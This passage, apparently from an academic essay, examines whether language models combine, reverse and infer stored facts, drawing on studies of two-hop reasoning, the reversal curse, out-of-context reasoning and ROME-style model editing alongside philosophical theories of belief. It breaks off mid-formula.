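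A stored answer can also conflict with a computed one. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), what a network has memorised interferes with the general method until late in training. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy during this period. A network could therefore compute that 100 + 50 is 37 and still give another answer because memorisation outweighed the computation. Judging by its answer, we would say that it couldn't do the sum, even though a log of its internal judgments might include 37.

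### Whether these networks believe anything

None of these tests requires the networks to have beliefs, and there is little reason to think that the addition network believes 100 + 50 is 37. It has no goals for the belief to serve and no other beliefs for it to combine with. An interpretationist can predict the finished network's behaviour as well by saying that it adds modulo 113 as by attributing 12,769 separate beliefs to it. Its states could count as generalized attitudes in Chalmers's sense, but that sense is broad enough that a thermostat's states could count too.

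The case for attributing beliefs is slightly stronger for the networks trained on facts, because they use a fact both to answer direct questions and to reach further conclusions. One objection is that their facts aren't about anything, because the researchers generated them at random and the names don't refer to anyone. A defender could reply that people have beliefs about fictional characters, but people know what a character is, and the networks have nothing comparable.

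A functionalist might object more to the second copy. The ordinary network that learned to compose uses one copy of "Michelle was born in 1964" to answer direct questions and a separate copy to answer questions about Barack's wife. If someone changed only the first copy to 1965, the network would presumably give 1965 as Michelle's birth year and 1964 as the birth year of Barack's wife. It would be odd to call this one belief with two uses. The comparison network is closer to having a single belief about someone's age, since it seems to use the same stored fact to state the age and to compare it with others.

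## Language models asked to combine two facts they know

Researchers chose every fact and every combination of facts in the small networks' training data. Nobody has that control over the text a commercial language model learns from. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may find Texas first and then the capital of Texas. But plenty of text mentions Dallas and Austin together, so the model may also have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin.

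This is a *two-hop question*, one whose answer follows from two facts that share an item. The shared item, called the bridge entity, is Texas in this case. A model can answer correctly without combining the facts, and a wrong answer shows that it failed to combine them only if it knew both.

### Making the test fair

To check that a model knows both facts, researchers ask about each one separately and keep only the two-hop questions for which it gets both right. The share of these that it still gets wrong is the *compositionality gap*:

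gap = 1 − (questions with both facts and the combination right) / (questions with both facts right).

If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and gets 60 of the combinations right, the gap is 40%.

Researchers also have to exclude shortcuts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes a test item about where the company that makes the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters. The company is Toyota and its headquarters are in the city of Toyota, so a model could answer correctly by repeating a word from the question. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) excludes questions like this, as well as any chain of facts in which two items that aren't neighbours have a direct link in Wikidata, the public database that supplied the facts.

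A subtler shortcut comes from the training text. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born should find 1984 and then the United States. But many pages mention Johansson and the United States together, so the model could guess the answer without finding the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore exclude questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, models did far better when the intermediate answer was a country than when it was a year. The strictest method is to invent the facts, so that no existing text can have combined them.

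Finally, researchers stop the model from writing out its steps by switching off its reasoning mode or showing it examples that contain only questions and answers. The model then has to produce the first token of its answer in one forward pass, which sets the limit k.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The Dallas question would fail Yang and colleagues' test, so a right answer to it proves very little. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku instead. They re-described its activations using units that people can interpret, much as sparse auto-encoders do, and traced which units contributed to which others. Units for Dallas contributed to units for Texas. The Texas units, together with units that favour naming a capital, then led to "Austin".

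The researchers also replaced the Texas units with units for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, which has no special connection to Sacramento, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. The network must be able to find a state's capital by taking the state from an intermediate result rather than from the prompt.

But Lindsey and colleagues found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the answer seems to be partly stored and partly computed, like the addition network's answers midway through training. The trace also covers only one question, about a famous city, so we can't infer from it how often the model combines facts in this way.

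### Bridges that arrive too late

An earlier study, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024), suggests why a model might find the bridge and still fail. Given prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the network identified the performer, John Lennon, in its early layers and worked towards Yoko Ono only in later ones. By then, it may have passed the layers where it could have looked up Lennon's spouse. The small networks that couldn't combine isolated facts had the same difficulty.

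To test this explanation, the researchers took an activation from a later layer, put it back in at an earlier one and let the network continue from there. The network could then use its earlier layers again, now with Lennon already identified. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, this produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers. That figure is somewhat generous, because there are many pairs to try and only one has to work. Still, it suggests that in many of these failures the model had all the information it needed.

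This order does not always hold when a question combines more than two facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on questions that combine up to four. They inserted activations from the question into a second prompt, designed to make the model name what those activations encoded. For two facts, the order was what Biran and colleagues would expect. For four facts, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word of the question, while the first bridge entity became readable only at layer 5.6, at the name of the question's subject. If the model worked through the facts strictly one at a time, the answer could not be available before the bridge entities it depends on.

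Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring up many associated items at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select from these. Their measurements of the earliest layers are only a rough guide, because the network keeps computing after the transplant and might do some of the work while processing the second prompt. But if they are right, finding the bridge entity in a network's activations is even weaker evidence that the network used it to produce the answer than it was for the small networks. The entity might only be one of the many associated items that came up.

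### Right answers with no sign of the bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick found many correct answers for which no bridge was visible. They gave Llama 3 3B tasks that apply one relation and then another, such as giving the Spanish for the opposite of an English word or the birth year of a film's director. They then read the model's activations at each layer by passing them directly to the stage that normally turns the final layer's output into a word.

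On the Spanish task, the English opposite nearly always appeared before the Spanish answer, as with "authentic" before "auténtico" when the prompt word was "bogus". On the film task, the director almost never appeared, even when the model got the year right. Across all the examples analysed, 82% had either a strong signal for the intermediate item or hardly any. The strength of the signal on a task had little to do with the model's accuracy. A second method of reading the activations gave similar results, as did an intervention on them, so the director's absence is probably not just a fault of one tool.

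The way the network represents words best predicted whether an intermediate item was missing. The network has one list of numbers for each word as input and another for each word as output. For some tasks, adding the same fixed list of numbers to each input's list brings it close to the right output's list. The better this worked for a task, the less sign there was of an intermediate item, and this relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. So the network may be able to go more or less directly from a film's title to its director's birth year, perhaps because the title's numbers reflect when the film came out, which narrows down when the director was born.

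Neither the table network nor the rule network worked like this. If the network uses the same shift for every film, it has no separate entry for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, but it also doesn't work the year out from the facts that Martin Scorsese directed the film and was born in 1942.

A model can also use information about the bridge without being able to state it. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) put two documents in the prompt, one about the bridge and one with the final answer, and kept only questions that models couldn't answer without both. They also asked about each step separately. When everything was in English, 7% of Gemma 3 27B's right answers to two-hop questions came with a wrong answer about the bridge and a right answer about the second step. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in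 another language, the share rose to 33%.

The model evidently used the first document in these cases, even though it failed a direct question about it. When the researchers deleted words from that document, the right answer generally became less probable, and adding other documents on similar topics made the model much less accurate. Keeping only the questions for which a model can state both facts may therefore discard some cases in which it combines them.

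### Facts that models know but don't combine

Models fail most clearly when both facts are invented. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that combined two of them. The models were highly accurate when they could write out the steps, so they had learned the facts, but they failed when they had to answer without writing out the steps. They could succeed without written steps when one fact was invented and the other was an ordinary fact from their original training.

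This last result is hard to explain if knowing a fact is all or nothing, because the models could state the invented facts too. One possible explanation is that ordinary facts appear in many contexts during training, sometimes as part of a longer inference, whereas invented facts appear only in sentences that state them.

The small networks couldn't use an isolated fact as a second step either, because their upper layers had never learned to look it up. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers of one network extra training on the isolated facts, in the form that the lower layers produce. The network became much better at combining these facts, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. It is not known whether GPT-4o fails for the same reason.

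Combining two facts can be hard for a model even when it doesn't have to look them up in its weights. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a prompt of seven short sentences that contained all the facts needed. Three sentences each give a person's birth year. Three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

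He trained 64 models on one or two trillion tokens each. With no irrelevant text in the prompt, they answered at least 99% of questions about a birth year that the prompt stated directly. On the two-hop question, nearly all of them stayed within five points of guessing. The exceptions were the largest Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, which had 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and reached about 50%. If a model followed the link in a share s of cases and guessed in the rest, then

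s + (1 − s)/3 = 1/2,

which gives s = 1/4. So a score of 50% is what we would expect from a model that combined the facts only a quarter of the time. Even this advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

These models had not been further trained to act as assistants. Allen-Zhu thinks the main remedy is to include examples of such reasoning early in training. Larger models with more training do much better when the facts are in the prompt.

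### Large models in 2026

Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, the largest of which had 2.8 trillion parameters. They report results for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on questions based on Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" These questions used chains of one to six facts, with 200 chains of each length. A chain counted for a model only if the model could answer a separate question about every fact in it.

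Relying on memory, the models got between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions right, so their compositionality gaps were between 36% and 63%. With four or more facts, no model got more than 12% right. The extra steps alone would produce a smaller drop. A chain of four facts has three joins, and if each succeeded independently at the best two-hop rate, the best model would get 0.64³, or about 26%, of the questions right.

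The researchers also stated the facts in the prompt, with invented names in place of the real ones and 16 similar chains mixed in as decoys. Every model then answered all the two-hop questions correctly, and at least 94% of those with three facts. With six facts, accuracy was between 4% and 29%. It rose to between 36% and 71% when the prompt used the real names, which let the models also draw on memory.

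Models can therefore carry out the inference that a two-hop question requires when the prompt states both premises, but they often fail when they have to recall both from memory. Someone who sees a model combine two facts from a prompt could easily be wrong to assume that it will do the same with facts from its training.

Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt states them. In another test, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. Asked to name a point next to a given one, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right at least 99% of the time. Asked for a point exactly two steps away, they were right only 9% to 40% of the time. On average there are about eight such points, so a point picked at random would be right about 14% of the time. The same models do much better on the Wikidata questions, perhaps because each question names the relations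 to follow and has only one answer. In the network, a model has to choose its own route and make sure that there isn't a shorter one.

Scores also depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions. Liu and colleagues report how their two older models did on questions for which they knew every separate fact:

| Facts to combine | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
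| Three | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| Four | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

Llama 3 8B is very small by 2026 standards, yet its 41% on four facts is more than three times the best score in ImplicitHop. Shortcuts probably helped it with some of these questions, since it is unlikely to be better at combining facts, whereas Detkov and colleagues had removed the chains that offered obvious shortcuts. The 37% to 64% range is therefore the better estimate of what large open models could do from memory in 2026. The strongest closed models may do better.

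Making a model larger helps only up to a point. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared versions of Llama 3 on four of their tasks. The gap shrank from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, but the version with 70 billion did just as well as the largest.

### Letting the model write out its steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared models that answer at once with models from the same developers that reason in writing first. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for the company's reasoning model, o4-mini. It fell less between DeepSeek's two models, from 41% to 31%. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than whether they write out steps. The prompts gave only examples of inputs and outputs, so some of the remaining errors may come from models having to work out which relations were involved.

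A more informative comparison starts from the same models. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models either to write out their steps or to give only the answer. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 33% to 55% on one set of two-hop questions and from 32% to 43% on the other.

Writing helps because it puts the bridge back into the input, so the network can use all its layers for the second step. Biran and colleagues' transplants and the Baton networks did something similar without any writing. Amos and colleagues also tried it, by having the model produce short notes while it processes the question. Their method compresses each note and adds it to the words that follow, near the network's first layer. Accuracy on the two sets was 55% and 43%, the same as with written steps.

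It seems to matter a good deal that the intermediate result gets back to the early layers, because training on worked steps doesn't seem to be enough. The model with notes had this training and the answer-only model didn't, but two other methods that also had it did much worse than the model with notes, reaching 34% and 29% on the first set and 33% and 36% on the second.

Written reasoning doesn't close the gap completely. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, Gemma had answered both separate questions correctly for up to 18% of the two-hop questions it got wrong. Telling it to think step by step helped only partly with these. It did much better when the researchers gave it the separate questions to answer first. Its average score for matching the words of the correct answer rose from 7% to 40%, so part of the difficulty is working out which steps to take.

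### Whether the model believes the conclusion

Suppose a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers "Austin". Researchers find a representation of Texas in its activations, and replacing it with one of California changes the answer to "Sacramento". The model can then derive in one forward pass that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, which makes it a real counterpart of the combining model in the Lima example. Here too, whether the model believed the proposition all along or came to believe it while answering depends on the theory of belief.

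In either case, the model differs from someone who works out that 97 is prime and then remembers it. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so the model has to identify Texas again in its next conversation. It will have to derive the proposition each time unless a developer trains it on the answer.

We can conclude less from a right answer when researchers can't find the bridge. The model may have stored the conclusion, or it may have used the bridge in a form that researchers couldn't read. In the film task, it may also have estimated the year from something else about the film. A dispositionalist might attribute the belief in any of these cases, provided the model gives the same answer however people ask and relies on it elsewhere. But we would have no grounds for saying that the model believes the director of *Cape Fear* was born in 1942 *because* it believes that Scorsese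 directed the film. If it estimated the year, it is also doubtful that it believes the director was born in 1942 at all. Similarly, someone who guesses that a woman called Doris was born in the 1930s may be right, but is relying on general knowledge about names and has no information about Doris herself.

When a model knows two facts by the usual test but wrongly answers a question that combines them, the failure is direct evidence against closure. Ruth would at least have said that the pharmacy was shut if anyone had asked her. A model that fails within a single forward pass lacks even that readiness, so within that limit it lacks what Audi calls a disposition to believe. If it succeeds when it can write out its reasoning first, it has the disposition under that more generous limit. We should then say that the conclusion is merely implied for a product that has to answer at once, and derivable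 for one that can reason first.

A model that fails to combine two facts usually still gives an answer. If it answers "Houston" immediately but "Austin" after writing out the steps, we could attribute two contradictory beliefs to it, but "Houston" is weak evidence of a belief. Similarly, many people first answer ten cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle, and those who check that answer abandon it without learning anything new about the prices. Reporting the model's answer under each condition is more informative than choosing one as what it really believes.

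A model's failure to combine two facts can also cast doubt on whether it believes them. Cherniak held that a believer must make at least some of the useful inferences from what she believes. Balesni and colleagues' models could state each invented fact but couldn't combine two of them in one pass. If they could only state the facts, they might have learned only to complete certain sentences, and it would be hard to say they believed them. The best reason to think they did believe the facts is that they could combine them when they wrote out the steps.

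## Statements a model learns from training on other statements

Even when a model needs just one fact to answer a question, it may have learned only to complete certain sentences. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on invented statements, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model could often say who Daphne Barrington was, but when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it never gave her name.

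### Facts that work in only one direction

The *reversal curse* is a model's failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". The training data contained 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each worded in 30 ways. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest version of GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer 96.7% of the time for the description-first facts and 50.0% for the name-first facts. (A description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.) When the question reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%.

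The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, in case the models needed to see that such sentences can be reversed, but this didn't help. The researchers then checked whether the description made the right name even slightly more probable than a random one, and found no detectable difference in 12 training runs on models of four sizes.

As a control, they put the fact in the prompt instead, along with three worked examples of reversing a sentence. GPT-3 models of every size then reversed at least 96% of the facts, and nearly all the models reversed every fact. So a model can derive "B is A" in a forward pass when "A is B" is in the prompt, but not when "A is B" is only in the weights, even though it still implies "B is A". This failure is starker than the failures on two-hop questions, because there is no second fact to look up.

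"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4 on real facts by asking it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named 1,573 of them, or 79%. When given the name of one of those 1,573 parents and ten attempts to name the celebrity child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

This test is less controlled than the one with invented names, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. Presumably, far more pages introduce Tom Cruise and then his mother than the other way round. GPT-4 may also have avoided identifying private individuals, but Llama 1 models that hadn't been trained to refuse such questions showed the same pattern.

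### Why the other direction is missing

This is partly because language models learn by predicting text from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, but not predicting A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about B to the network's representation of A, while nothing pushes it to add information about A to its representation of B.

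Another possibility is that models haven't learned that relations such as "parent of" and "child of" are inverses. *DiffER* (2026) found signs of this in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing words and don't have to work from left to right. The models were nearly perfect on questions like "Who is A's parent?" that matched their training, but did much worse on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same person.

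Wang and Sun (2025) offer a third explanation in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They trained small networks on six pairs of inverse relations. The training data included facts about some entities in both directions and facts about others in only one. When a single input item stood for each entity, the networks learned to reverse the one-way facts. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 would mean it always ranked second. When each entity had a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was zero.

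Wang and Sun think that a network recognises a name in its lower layers when it reads it, but assembles a name in its upper layers when it predicts it, and that nothing ties these two representations together. The small networks that couldn't combine isolated facts had a similar problem. When Wang and Sun made their networks predict an entity in the form in which the lower layers recognise it, the networks learned to reverse facts. But their performance fell as more entities shared parts of their names. The reason is that learning about one person also changes what the network has stored about people with similar names. If *a* and *b* are the representations of two people, and α and β are the activations that produce them, one training step changes *a* by

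Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the error and η is the step size. The second term comes entirely from the other person, and disappears only if α and β don't overlap.

### Learning the reverse without inferring it

The simplest remedy is to train on the reverse direction too. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies another remedy, training the model to restore a hidden part of a sentence. On the reversed celebrity facts, this raised accuracy from near zero to 86.4% for BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right.

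The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reverse question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts used in this test. So the networks could only get from the description to the name if they had been trained to do exactly that. Hiding "Daphne Barrington" in the sentence about her film trains the network to get from the film to her name, so it doesn't need to infer her name from the fact it has stored in the other direction.

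The activations also suggest that these networks stored the two directions separately. Just before a network answered, its activations for a fact were far from its activations for the reverse. In BERT, they were about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts. A simple probe also found no distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. But the network is about to produce a different name in each case, so its activations would probably differ somewhat even if both answers came from one stored fact. A more informative test would be to change one direction and see whether the other changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite a model-editing method in which an edit to one direction doesn't carry over to the other.

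### A city that no training sentence identifies

Models can also learn propositions that no sentence in their training data states. In one of five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris without written reasoning or examples in the prompt.

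| Task | What the training examples gave | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from an unnamed city | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Functions | One input and output at a time | The function's definition | Defined most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| Coins | One toss at a time | Whether heads has a probability of 0.7 or 0.8 | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models leaned the right way |
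| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions the data came from | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

In the first task, the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just pick a nearby one. Each unnamed city had 5,045 training examples. The model could also use its conclusion as a premise. When it was asked to choose a food commonly eaten in the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

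The model could have worked out the city when asked, by recalling the distances and combining them. Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because GPT-3.5 failed when they put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer. It did little or no better with 200 examples than with 10. In the reversal curse, by contrast, models could draw the conclusion from the prompt but not from training. The argument isn't conclusive, since using examples in a prompt may differ from using information stored in the weights. But if the model can't identify the city from distances in the prompt, it probably can't do so when it also has to recall them in the same forward pass.

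### Adding one fixed vector

The network can learn something surprisingly simple in such cases. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the tasks on locations and functions with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They left its original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights in one layer. They looked at what the extra weights added to the activations at 40 points in two passages, one from the training data and one about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line.

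So the researchers replaced the extra weights with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations. In these two tasks, they added the same vector every time the city's or function's codename appeared. This worked at least as well as the extra weights. They explain this by proposing that the model already had a representation of, say, Paris that it used for many kinds of question, and that training pushed the codename towards it. One vector seems unlikely to hold thousands of separate distances, so the result supports the view that the model identifies the city during training.

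The vectors that training found were not much like the difference between "Paris" and the codename, and repeated runs found different vectors. The result also depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they added extra weights to every layer, the model could answer almost none of the test questions about locations or functions. They suspect that it had fitted the training examples too closely. Models trained on the same evidence can therefore differ in whether they learn the conclusion it implies.

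In another task, the researchers trained the model always to choose the safer of two options, without labelling either option as safe. The model could then describe itself as cautious. The ten words closest to one of its vectors included "lowering" and "cautious", but also the unrelated word "clarinet". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a single vector was enough to reproduce what models had learned in tasks of this kind. The same push towards caution could affect both a model's choices and its description of itself, without the model noticing its choices and concluding from them that it is cautious.

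### Proof and usefulness in training

When "A is B" states an identity, "B is A" follows from it because identity is symmetrical. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" can also be deduced from "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", given the meanings of "mother" and "son" and the fact that Cruise is male.

Parity is the only one of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks with a conclusion that the training examples could prove. If three hidden values add up to an odd number and two of them do as well, the third must be 0. No list of inputs and outputs proves what a function does with numbers that aren't on the list, and any series of tosses could come from either coin. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Exact distances from three cities would normally fix a position on the globe, but the researchers added random errors to the distances. Even an exact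 position would show only that City 50337 is where Paris is, and the name could still belong to a suburb.

The models therefore missed an almost trivial deduction but reached several conclusions that didn't strictly follow. Closure accounts poorly for both results. It implies that the models believed the reversed facts, and it gives no reason to attribute the belief about Paris to them, because that belief doesn't follow from what they have stored.

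Whether a conclusion helps with the training task seems to be a better guide to whether a model will draw it. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps the model predict its distance from Sydney, so training favours a network that has drawn this conclusion. Knowing who directed "A Journey Through Time" doesn't help the model complete a sentence that already begins with the director's name. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models learn the reverse direction only when training requires it.

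Models can sometimes get from B to A without such training if they have a rule to apply. In the functions task, GPT-3.5 could work out an input from an output even though training had always shown the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it used its existing knowledge of how to invert simple functions. A model that has learned that a function adds 14 can subtract 14 from an output to find the input. It has no comparable rule for getting from the title of an invented film to its director.

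Learning from scattered evidence can also produce false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models associate concepts that appear together, whether or not they are related. Suppose training describes several people who live in Lyon, speak French and play the oboe. A model that then learns of another resident of Lyon may reasonably conclude that she speaks French, but by the same process it may also conclude, without good reason, that she plays the oboe.

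### When a model derives a proposition and whether it stores it

A model can derive a proposition from what it learned in training when somebody asks about it. It can also derive the proposition during training and store the result, or store the proposition without ever deriving it.

| Proposition | When the model derives it | Whether it is stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| City 50337 is Paris | Probably during training | Yes |
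| A certain food is common in City 50337 | Probably when asked | No |
| "B is A", when the prompt says "A is B" | When asked | Not in the weights |
| "B is A", after training that hides A | It doesn't, because training teaches it directly | Yes |

After training, the model could in principle lose all the distances and still say that City 50337 is Paris. But its answer about the food seems to depend on having identified the city, so changing that identification should change the answer. Since a model can derive facts during training, a company that removes every statement of a dangerous fact from its training data may still end up with a model that has stored the fact, if enough evidence for it remains in the data.

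When a model reaches a conclusion also affects how we describe its beliefs. A functionalist could say that GPT-3.5, unlike the combining model in the Lima example, came to believe its conclusion before anyone asked, and that it didn't need to infer the conclusion consciously or see it stated in its training data.

### A missing belief or a failure to retrieve it

The reversal curse could mean either that the model doesn't believe that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington, or that it believes this but can't retrieve the belief when the question mentions only the film.

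Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, favour the second reading. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed that order. This gap is much smaller than GPT-4's, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. Letting GPT-5 reason first reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

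With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any model and was easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. They compare this to having a name on the tip of your tongue and recognising it as soon as you hear it.

But multiple-choice questions supply the missing name. Suppose a model has learned to name the Boardwalk as the club where Oasis played its first gig, but not to name Oasis when given the club. Asked which of four bands first played there, it can recall where each band first played and choose the one that matches. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, by letting the model list likely bands and check each one. This checking takes several steps even when the question is about only one fact. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, think that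 reasoning mainly helps models retrieve stored facts, because each question is about a single fact.

Berglund and colleagues used a kind of recognition test that avoids this problem. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the right name and a wrong one, without showing the models either name, and the models failed. The facts in that test were invented and appeared in training in only one order, whereas facts from Wikipedia may well appear elsewhere in both orders. Each reading could therefore be right about different facts, if a current model has stored some in both directions and others in only one.

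Theories of belief also disagree about what the model would be missing. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, as Stalnaker thought, "A is B" and "B is A" express the same proposition, so nobody can believe one without the other. The model must then either have the belief and fail to use it, or lack the belief and only know how to finish a sentence. Elga and Rayo's access tables fit the first option, with one row for when the model is given the name and another for when it is given only the film. A representationalist could say that there are two beliefs, one for each sentence. But a person who had stored only "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" could presumably find that sentence by searching her memory for the film, which the network seems unable to do.

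Evidence from inside the network could help decide between the two readings. Suppose researchers ask who directed the film and the model fails to answer. If a probe trained on other facts could read "Daphne Barrington" from the model's activations, this would be good evidence that the model had retrieved at least part of the fact but failed to express it. It would also favour the second reading if researchers could get the model to name her through an intervention that did not itself supply her name. Biran and colleagues used an intervention of this kind on two-hop questions, returning later activations to an earlier layer. If editing what the model says about Barrington also changed what it could say about the film's director, that would suggest that one stored fact supports both answers.

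The first reading would gain support if thorough searches of the network found no trace of her name when the question mentioned only the film, and if she became a more probable answer only when something else brought up her name. Existing evidence points this way for facts that appeared in training in only one direction, since the right name is no more probable than a random one and hiding other parts of the sentence during training doesn't help. But the first finding concerns only the model's output, and the name could be present inside the network without affecting what the model writes.

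The entry "believes that Daphne Barrington directed the film" in Chalmers's log would correctly predict the model's answers to questions about her, but not to questions about the film. An entry that also gave the cue, such as "can retrieve the film from her name", would not wrongly predict its answers about the film. The same kind of entry would also accurately describe someone who can recite the alphabet forwards but has to stop and think when asked which letter comes before Q.

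## Changing a premise and checking what follows from it

Researchers can test whether a model derives a conclusion from a premise by changing the premise and asking about the conclusion. Editing what a model says about Daphne Barrington and then asking who directed her film is one use of this test. Similarly, if an edit moves Pizarro's death to Trujillo, only the combining model should then name Trujillo as the capital of Peru.

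### How the test can mislead

A model may keep a conclusion after the edit even if it normally derives the conclusion from the edited premise. Other premises may support it, such as that Peru's president lives in Lima. The model may also store two copies of the premise, as some of the small networks did, so that the edit changes the copy it uses to say where Pizarro died but not the one it uses to find the capital. Or the model might keep Lima as the capital and stop accepting that the capital is the city where Pizarro died.

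An edit can also change answers that never depended on the premise, because some edits break the model. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli studied a popular editing method that could ruin a model when used to change a single fact, and traced the fault to irregularities in the method's code. Edits may also spread to anything the network represents in a similar way. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that such similarities are the main reason related answers change. If so, moving Pizarro's death could affect what the model says about Peru without the model inferring anything.

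Researchers therefore need to check that the model gives the new premise in several wordings, that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and that its new conclusion is the one the premise supports. The last check matters because an answer of "Arequipa" instead of "Trujillo" may only show that the edit damaged the model.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The best-known edit of this kind is in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It changed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

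They located a fact by running the network normally, then running it again with noise added to the numbers that represent the subject's name, so that it no longer gave the right answer. During the noisy run, they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations just before the answer worked, as expected. Restoring those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also worked, which was a surprise. Further tests pointed to the MLPs in those layers, components that process each position in the text separately. The researchers concluded that the MLPs work like a lookup table, in which the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" is a key and what the model knows about the tower is the value.

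Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one entry in this table. Let W be a matrix of weights in one MLP, which turns a key k into the value Wk. Let k\* be the key for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over a number of short texts that end with the name. The researchers search for a value v\* that makes the network answer "Rome" but leaves its continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" much as it was. They then look for new weights Ŵ that turn k\* into v\* and change the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

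Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

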